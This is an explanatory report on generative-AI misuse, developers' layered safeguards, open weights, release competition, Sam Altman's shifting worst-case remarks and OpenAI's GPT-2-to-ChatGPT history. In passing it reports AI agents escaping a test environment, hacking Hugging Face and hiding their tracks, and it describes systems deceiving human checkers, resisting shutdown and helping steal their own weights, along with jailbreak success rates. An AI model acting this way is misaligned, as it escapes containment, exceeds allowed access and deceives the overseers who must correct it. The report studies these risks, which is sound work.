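# Preventing the misuse of generative AI: developers' safeguards and the race to release

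## What misuse is, how developers try to prevent it, and why competition matters

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code in answer to a request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each chatbot runs on a model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts by training on huge quantities of text and other data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that finds faults in software is as useful to an attacker as to someone fixing the faults. Much the same is true of models that can help with chemistry, write persuasive text or create photographic portraits.

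Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause harm. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Developers have built safeguards while racing one another to release better models, so their decisions about how much protection is enough have usually been commercial decisions as well.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts harms largely by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse, the user intends harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, nobody does. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system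 pursues something its developers and users did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human checking even though it "knows", in a loose sense, that they are wrong.

The sorting is practical, because the remedies differ. Ordinary testing catches many accidents, but it does little against a determined adversary.

In practice, a case can fit more than one category. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system recruiting a criminal to help steal its own weights. More commonly, a chatbot gives a malicious user instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, so the user has misused it and it has also failed to behave as its developer intended. A teenager might also make a fake picture of a classmate as a joke, and the picture then spreads as abuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, combined two of these categories when he spoke of "accidental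 misuse" in January 2023.

Developers also disagree about whether misuse depends on the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define misuse as use that goes against that intent. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead counts any use that violates laws and democratic values, such as censorship and surveillance. If a government spied on its citizens with a developer's consent, it would be misusing the model under OpenAI's definition but not under Google DeepMind's. The broader definition seems better, since the developer's consent does not protect the people under surveillance.

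Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but the tension already exists in any chatbot, which has to follow instructions well and still refuse some of them.

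### Everyday and catastrophic misuse

Most misuse of generative AI so far consists of familiar kinds of wrongdoing that the technology has made easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, describes fraudsters who clone a relative's voice to ask for money and executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors. In one study it cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

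Propaganda is harder to judge. In one experiment, people shifted their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking with another person. Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of manipulation outside the laboratory but, as of the end of 2025, no sign that it was widespread. Nobody has good totals for any of these harms, because victims are often too embarrassed to report them and most counts come from databases of known incidents.

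Catastrophic misuse would be a single biological, chemical or cyber attack on a national or global scale. Concern about it is based mainly on what models can do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

In his opinion essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) distinguishes cyberattacks, which are commonplace, from biological attacks, which require materials, manufacturing and secrecy as well as knowledge. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but is less sure about biology. He regards refusals by models as a way to gain time for better defences, such as early detection of outbreaks.

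The two kinds of misuse get unequal attention. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts misuse and crime among the most pressing current risks and calls the conditions for a catastrophe poorly understood. Developers' formal safety policies, however, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues note that they put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate images. That focus makes sense if risks are ranked by their worst case, but it means the policies do less to address a harm that already has many victims.

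### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's computers and the user reaches it through a website or app.

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They have people rate sample answers, then adjust the model's weights so that it produces more of what the raters approved. They also collect jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was meant to refuse, and train the model to handle them correctly. Because this method depends on having examples, people keep finding new jailbreaks. For some requests, the right answer depends on who is asking. A question about weaknesses in a country's plans for a biological attack, for example, could come from a health official or an attacker. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the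 training data so that the model never learns it. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering works better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour.

Developers also run classifiers alongside the model. These are separate models that score requests or answers and flag or block those in a forbidden category. Anthropic's are among the best known, and a later section covers their design. Developers have to choose the score at which each classifier acts. A stricter cut-off stops more attackers but also blocks more students and virologists with legitimate questions. Running the classifiers also takes computing power.

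Each request also comes from an account, so the developer can check who holds it, refuse some people outright, and link one conversation to the next. Linking conversations helps because a harmful project can look innocent when each question is read alone. Automated tools and staff later search the records for patterns and close the accounts of people they catch. This monitoring often comes too late to stop the first answer, but it can prevent later ones.

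A developer may decide that some capabilities should not be available to the public. It can then limit them to vetted users, such as security researchers, an approach called trusted access, or it can withhold the model. Most leading developers now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that defines capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and the safeguards or release decisions that apply at each one. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical".

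OpenAI's reason for stacking safeguards is that all of them would have to fail before harm got through. If each of three layers missed one bad request in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one in a thousand would pass. The misses are probably related, however, since wording that disguises a request from the model may well disguise it from a classifier too. Attackers can also try again. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. Even a defence that stops 93% of attempts can therefore fail against someone who keeps trying, which is a good reason to close an account after the third or fourth suspicious try.

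### Uplift

Blocking an answer achieves little if the person can find it elsewhere. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices get a week and a search engine to repair a faulty procedure for growing harmless yeast, and 20 succeed. Another 100 get a model as well, and 30 succeed, so the uplift is 10 percentage points. But if 28 would have succeeded with a rival's model that is already on sale, the new model adds only 2 points over that rival. Policy researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds to what already exists. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions add up. In this example, five releases that each add 2 points would raise the number of novices who succeed from 20 to 30, even though no single release looked alarming.

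Real trials have given mixed results. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review several that compared people using a model with people who had only the internet:

- OpenAI tested 100 participants on questions about creating biological threats and found at most a slight gain from GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant.
- In a randomised study of 153 novices doing laboratory work, models from mid-2025 did not significantly raise the number who completed the tasks, though they brought modest progress on intermediate steps.
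- On eight sets of tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without.

The pattern suggests that models help more with thinking than with hands-on laboratory work. One later analysis disputes this, arguing that researchers overestimate how much the need for hands-on skill protects us. The models in the laboratory study are also well over a year old, so its result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

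Uplift also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues expect that someone who has studied biology at university may gain more than a beginner, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed. A single uplift figure for "the public" therefore hides the effect on the group that matters most, people with some training and bad intentions.

### Open weights

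Nearly all the safeguards described so far assume that the developer is running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Users don't need an account with the developer, can run the model without anyone monitoring their conversations, and can leave out any separate classifier. Refusal training is built into the weights, but it can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Meta model for under $200 of computing. Developers also can't undo a release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

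The case for open weights is still strong. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but downloadable weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries build on models they could not afford to train. Outsiders can inspect the model for flaws, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

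How much the danger grows depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best downloadable models at 32 on its index of general ability, against 58 for the leading model. Within two weeks the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for download (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). That model scores 46. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare before an ability that closed developers guard appears in an open model without safeguards.

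### The developers and the pressure to release

In mid-November 2026, three companies held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' ranking (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two, and the company favours keeping frontier models closed, though it released two smaller open-weight models in 2025.
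- Anthropic makes the Claude models, also favours closed frontier models, and held the other top place with Claude Fable 5.2.
- Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Gemini 4 Neon came third, and was its fourth release in seven weeks.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the Llama models with open weights and still counts among the advocates of openness.
- xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the chatbot Grok. Its 2025 framework tied safeguards to scores on public tests of dangerous abilities.
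- The main open-weight developers are Chinese: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, and Z.ai with GLM.

A developer that delays a finished model for extra testing bears the losses from the delay, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Its customers can switch to a rival. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $6.86 a task against $12.61, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised the lower cost in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Losing customers reduces the revenue that helps pay for the computers that train the next model. Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may leave too, and a company that has fallen behind has less influence when governments ask the leading developers what rules would work. Its rivals face the same pressures. Two laboratories might each test for three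 months if they had no competitors. But if each expects the other to release after two, both have a reason to do the same, and then to worry that the other will release after six weeks. Both can end up releasing sooner than either thinks wise. Shah and colleagues call this danger a "race to the bottom on safety". A later section considers whether one laboratory's restraint can achieve anything while others press on.

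Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent misuse, since a scandal loses customers and misuse can slow the adoption of the whole technology. Early release can be defended on safety grounds. Under its doctrine of iterative deployment, OpenAI holds that developers and society learn to handle AI by using successive systems in public, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A company that believed this would release early even without competitors, so an early date alone cannot show that rivalry drove the decision. Better evidence would be that the company cut a test short or left a known weakness in place because a rival was about to launch. Barak warns against solving the problem by having fewer competitors. Restricting advanced AI to a chosen few concentrates power, which Barak counts among the ways AI development could go badly wrong.

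## Sam Altman's "lights out" remark and how developers have described the worst case since

### The interview of January 2023

On 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman in San Francisco at an event held by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. Someone in the audience asked him what he saw as the best and worst cases for AI.

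Altman said the best case was so good that he found it hard to imagine, but he described systems that discover more in a year than humanity has in 70,000. The bad case, he said, "is like lights out for all of us". He immediately added that he was "more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term". He started to describe someone getting hold of something "super powerful", then broke off to say that he did not mean an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought traditional safety thinkers reveal a lot about themselves when they imagine what advanced AI will be like. But he could see the accidental misuse case clearly, and he wanted much more work on safety and alignment.

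Some of the press coverage joined Altman's two sentences. PC Gamer's headline was *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, although the article, by Jorge Jimenez, quoted the sentences separately. Fortune's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) quoted the "lights out" line and left out misuse, which is closer to what Altman said. He named an outcome, without a cause or a date, and then a nearer danger that worried him more. He did not say that the danger would lead to the outcome. Still, PC Gamer's reading is an easy mistake to make, because he went straight from one to the other and never said what else would cause that outcome.

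"Accidental misuse" is an odd phrase, since people who misuse a tool usually mean to. It could plausibly mean someone unintentionally doing enormous damage with a very powerful system. That would explain why Altman's remedy was alignment work, which does little to stop a terrorist whose system follows instructions.

In the same interview, Altman said he hoped the world would have several AGIs, so that nobody would "get too powerful". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. He also said OpenAI would release its technology more slowly than people would like. When Loizos mentioned that Google had told staff its own system was too imperfect to launch, Altman said he hoped people would hold Google to that "when they launch something anyway".

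### From accidental to deliberate misuse

Later in 2023 an interviewer asked Altman what he had meant by "lights out". Altman replied, in an exchange reprinted by HotAir, that it would be wrong to pretend there was not "a pretty serious misuse case". He compared AI to nuclear technology, whose developers had to think about bombs as well as power stations. This is the closest he came to PC Gamer's headline, because he cited misuse when asked about "lights out", but he did not say that misuse would kill everyone. When TIME raised the same line, he said he was confident that people could manage the danger, but also that "if AGI goes wrong, no bunker's going to help anyone".

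He named many other dangers that year. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) collected fifteen quotations, on subjects from new pathogens and cyberattacks to lost jobs. In a blog post that February, he warned that disaster could come from a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) or from an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in building one. He told ABC News that other developers would leave out some of OpenAI's safety limits. He also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war but did not specify how extinction would come about.

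His clearest ranking came on 22 July 2025, at a banking conference in Washington. Asked what kept him up at night, Altman described three "scary categories", which the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records in full:

- A "bad guy" gets superintelligence before the rest of the world can defend itself. An enemy of the United States might use it to design a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or empty people's bank accounts.
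- People lose control of an AI that does not want to be switched off. Altman called this "less of a concern to me than the first category", though very grave if it happened.
- The models "accidentally take over the world" without any malice. People come to rely on advice they cannot follow, until a president can do no better than accept whatever a future ChatGPT recommends.

That same week, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that he worried more about people using AI to do bad things than about AI deciding to do them, according to Business Today's *What keeps OpenAI CEO Sam Altman up at night?* (2025). A critic accused him in *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von* of acting as if the biggest risks did not exist. That is unfair as a description of his whole week, since he had just discussed loss of control with an audience of bankers.

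By mid-2025, the misuse Altman feared most was deliberate. His examples were terrible attacks that could cripple a country but not end humanity. In these statements he treats misuse as the more pressing danger, which is different from saying it could mean "lights out" for everyone.

### Loss of control moves to the front

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. To complete their test, about 700 agents then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. This was misalignment rather than misuse, because nobody had asked the agents to break in. Constantin (2026) reports in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* that Altman called it the worst accident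 OpenAI had seen.

His public statements over the next few months were much more about losing control:

- On 2 September he said that AI developers were "sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on alignment and safety would probably set their pace from then on (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*).
- In mid-September he wrote on X that AI could go "very badly" in two ways. Humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes the post.
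- On 15 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he repeated both dangers and said the world was right to fear AI companies with too much power.
- In an interview published in early October he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that the bad things included hacks, scams and misuse. A serious loss of control was not acceptable.
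- In early November he gave the same two dangers on an Indian podcast and said of the first that people might cede the future to AI and find that "we can't get it back" (TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*).

In July 2025 Altman ranked loss of control below an attack by a "bad guy". Fourteen months later he listed two risks, putting loss of control first and leaving out the attacker with a bioweapon.

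The second danger Altman described, a company using AI to force its worldview on everyone else, is still a form of misuse, but the misuser he now worries about already has power. Neither danger is new to him. Both closely match his blog post of February 2023, and his hope for several AGIs came from the same fear of concentrated power. The Hugging Face break-in probably explains some of the change in ranking, although Altman told Axios that his caution came from the speed of progress and not from one incident.

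Scams are clearly on the acceptable side of the line Altman drew in October, and loss of control is on the other. It is unclear from his reported remarks where a biological attack by a small group belongs, since it would be both misuse and a catastrophe. Others at OpenAI still talk about such attacks. In September its chief scientist published a warning about bioweapons and attacks on power grids (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Warns of Bioweapons and Grid Attacks*).

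### What other developers fear most

Anthropic has voiced both fears. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's latest Mythos model could endanger the financial sector and infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. That is mainly a worry about cyberattacks. The same month Anthropic warned of "loss of control" if AI systems began to design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* adds that Anthropic considered such self-improvement plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI treated it as a goal and predicted it would arrive by March 2028.

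Anthropic's staff became blunter in September. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Amodei published an essay warning of "serious" risks and calling for slower development. He puts the chance of doom at 10% to 25%, according to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. These figures are personal judgements that reflect how worried the people closest to the technology are, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them. Anthropic was already warning of loss of control in June, so its September statements seem to reflect growing alarm about the same subject.

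Elon Musk of xAI has changed his position the least. In September 2026 he pointed back to his 2014 post saying AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Shontell puts Musk's estimate of the chance of doom at 10% to 20%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Amodei, but Hassabis's signature is little evidence of whether he ranks misuse above loss of control.

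Supporters of open weights tend to fear instead that a few companies will end up controlling AI. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent defender of open models, thinks talk of catastrophe helps the companies that engage in it. Altman has moved partway towards the open-weight camp. In August 2026 he argued for open models and criticised people so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He and many of his critics therefore agree that concentrated power is a worst case, though they may disagree about whether OpenAI is part of it.

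### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics have argued for years that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. They repeated the point in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings shortly after filing preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic and well-known critic of AI hype, told the AFP news agency that their talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in rules that would hold back its competitors, a charge discussed in a later section.

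A customer or an investor could easily hear the warning as a sales pitch, and some of the evidence fits that reading. On 2 September, days before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Altman asked the world to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters".

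The critics disagree about the companies' motives, however. Some say companies frighten people to make their products seem impressive, while Marcus suspects that they promise restraint to calm a public that is already frightened. Altman seems to think fear is bad for business. In August 2026 he complained on a podcast that people building AI had been saying there was "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world", and that this made the technology seem "really scary" (Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). The complaint sits awkwardly with his own remark about "lights out for all of us", but it is also hard to reconcile with a plan to sell AI by scaring people.

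Developers give a different reason for speaking out. In the 2023 exchange that HotAir reprinted, Altman argued that the more people discuss the dangers, the better their chances of avoiding them. He told Shontell in September 2026 that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also called OpenAI's share sale "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. The delay is better evidence than the promise because it could hurt the company, but companies put off share sales for many reasons. In June 2023 Altman had ruled out going public any time soon because OpenAI might one day make decisions that investors would find very strange, but the company filed to go public three years later.

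The timing of a warning does not show whether it is sincere, because companies release models and raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to one or the other. A developer giving up revenue because of the danger it described would be better evidence, and later sections examine models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back. A warning can be true even if it serves the developer's interests. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own reports on the Hugging Face break-in, so the public does not have to rely on Altman's account of it.

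### Distant catastrophes and present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects that "the real danger is not in the future" but already here, in lost jobs, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets media attention out of proportion to its likelihood. Other analysts ABC News interviewed took the danger more seriously, including Peter Slattery of MIT, who nonetheless stressed how uncertain it is that AI can keep improving itself.

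It is hard to show that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Altman has often discussed both. At the banking conference in 2025, well before anyone asked about superintelligence, he said he was "terrified" that some banks still let customers move large sums with a voiceprint, which AI can now fake. He predicted a fraud crisis and added that OpenAI's decision not to release such technology would not stop some "bad actor" from doing so.

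The objection is stronger on priorities. When Altman tells Politico that the world should accept some hacks and scams, he is ranking harms by their worst case, as developers' formal safety policies tend to do. He may be right that the total benefits of wide access outweigh those harms. But the people who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams are often not those who gain from the technology, and so far the companies that profit from it have mostly decided how much of that harm is acceptable.

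## From GPT-2 to ChatGPT: how OpenAI moved from withholding to early release

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more. About half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

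OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

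Shevlane interviewed some of the people involved for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study of how AI laboratories control access to their work. Staff had been trying out GPT-2 during 2018, and some colleagues urged them not to release it before the US elections that November. A senior employee also described a "symbolic" motive, saying that OpenAI wanted to change the habit of publishing everything while the stakes were still low, so that the field would be ready when they were high.

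Even then, a rival's progress helped push OpenAI to announce its model, though not to release it. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about a related system and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use. The senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI's staff read the post and wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did.

### Nine months of staged release

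In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of GPT-2. A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

| 2019 | Largest version available | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
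| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on social effects and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Between release stages, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions and watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They saw people discussing misuse, but the talk had died down by mid-May and most of those involved understood little about the technology. A few people announced plans to misuse the model, but nobody seemed to be writing the code to do it.

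That is good evidence only about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe state-backed groups, which had the most resources and motive, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The outside researchers' results were less comforting. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public and nearly as convincing.

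OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but at that accuracy false alarms can outnumber correct detections when synthetic text is rare. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were synthetic, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 synthetic posts but wrongly flag 495 human ones. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

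### The charge of exaggeration

Many academic researchers disliked the decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce, in a tweet that Packt Hub collected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that journalists got access before researchers did, and cited the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". *The Gradient*, an AI magazine, published a plea to release the model and a defence of withholding it.

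Others built their own versions to try to show that the delay was pointless. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish it, then changed his mind after a researcher argued that the important thing was to establish a norm of caution. His copy also turned out to be weaker than he had thought. Two students at Brown University published a comparable model in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September.

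Shevlane found that all of these projects had run on Google's cloud computing service, and that Google had let Leahy and the Brown students use it for free. One of the Brown students explained that Google wanted research papers that showed off its chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. Competition in the chip market thus weakened a safeguard that Google's own AI researchers partly respected.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It delayed the public availability of a comparable model by roughly four to seven months, and several companies, including NVIDIA and Hugging Face, held back large models of their own. But restricting access also led to some of the copying. The Brown students, and a team at the University of Washington that built a fake-news generator called Grover, had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get adequate access.

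The critics were right that GPT-2 did little visible harm, but less right about the kind of harm to expect. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2025) reported that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write anti-American articles that mainstream Latin American outlets then published. OpenAI had feared something very similar six years earlier. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 decision and later co-founded Anthropic, argued in a retrospective essay, quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), that well-grounded forecasts of harm do come true eventually, but that forecasters are poor at judging when, on what scale and how badly. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

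### GPT-3: access through an interface

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API). Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's answer, so the weights never left the company. OpenAI said it chose this approach because selling access would pay for research, few customers could run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns).

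This solved the main weakness of the GPT-2 plan, under which each stage of release was permanent. It also gave OpenAI a product. Because the safest form of release was now also the profitable one, it is hard to tell how much safety and profit each influenced the decision.

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that misuse of the API "often comes in different forms than we feared most". The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. This is probably the best early evidence for learning through release, because two years of planning around GPT-2 had focused on the wrong risks.

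### ChatGPT and the rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and ran a classifier to warn about or block some content, but it told users that the model would sometimes comply anyway. Anyone could now use such a system without writing code. Altman announced that ChatGPT had gained a million users within five days.

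The most detailed early account of the timing came from Kevin Roose in The New York Times in February 2023. Roose reported that executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to have a chatbot ready in about two weeks. According to his unnamed sources, some executives worried that rivals would launch one before OpenAI could release GPT-4, its next major model. Executives also wanted feedback that would help them improve GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but held it back until March 2023.

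Google had held back several comparable systems. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but offered no public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. In 2022 it withheld its image generator Imagen, citing the risk of misuse. CNBC reported that Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that a chatbot's mistakes could damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. This caution came up in Altman's interview a month later.

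The three companies then moved within weeks of one another:

- Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, declared that "the race starts today". Ten days later, after long conversations had produced hostile and bizarre replies, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat.
- Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The New York Times reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that the executive in charge removed their recommendation. She replied that reviewers were not meant to decide whether an experiment went ahead and that she had added risks to their document.
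- Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In March 2023 it said that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It released Claude on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4.

Anthropic's explanation is the clearest of the three because the company itself said that rivals' progress had changed its calculation. It argued that releasing Claude would no longer push the field forward, which is different from saying that it had lowered its standards. Google's case is more troubling if the reviewers' account is right, because someone set aside a safety objection during a race. Even then, the reporting does not prove that Google would have heeded the objection with less competition.

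Microsoft and Google had both begun moving toward release before ChatGPT came out, although later accounts often make ChatGPT the sole cause of all this. OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, according to the Microsoft executive who led the Bing work, and Google had let members of the public on a waiting list try LaMDA that August. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in use and spending, which is fair as a description of what followed. ChatGPT clearly sped up both companies, but nobody can say by how many months.

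### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI explained its doctrine most fully in a February 2023 blog post and in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. Together they amount to this argument:

1. AI improves continuously. The first AGI will be one point in a series of ever more useful systems, so lessons from one system apply to the next.
2. Experts predict badly. Most forecasts about AI have been wrong, and planning "in a vacuum" misses real problems.
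3. Use by the public reveals threats that laboratory research does not.
4. Mistakes cost less while systems are weak. Waiting would leave developers with "one shot to get it right".
5. People and institutions adapt by living with a technology, and they need time to do it.

OpenAI concludes from this that releasing successive systems makes the next one safer. The experience with GPT-3 supports the claims about prediction and public use. The argument also depends on the developer noticing harm and being willing to slow down when it does. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among those dangers. Its 2025 statement did not mention racing.

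Critics attack the premise of continuity more than any other. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that the approach works best with frequent releases that change little. He doubted that OpenAI's next systems would fit that pattern. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning models as possible jumps.

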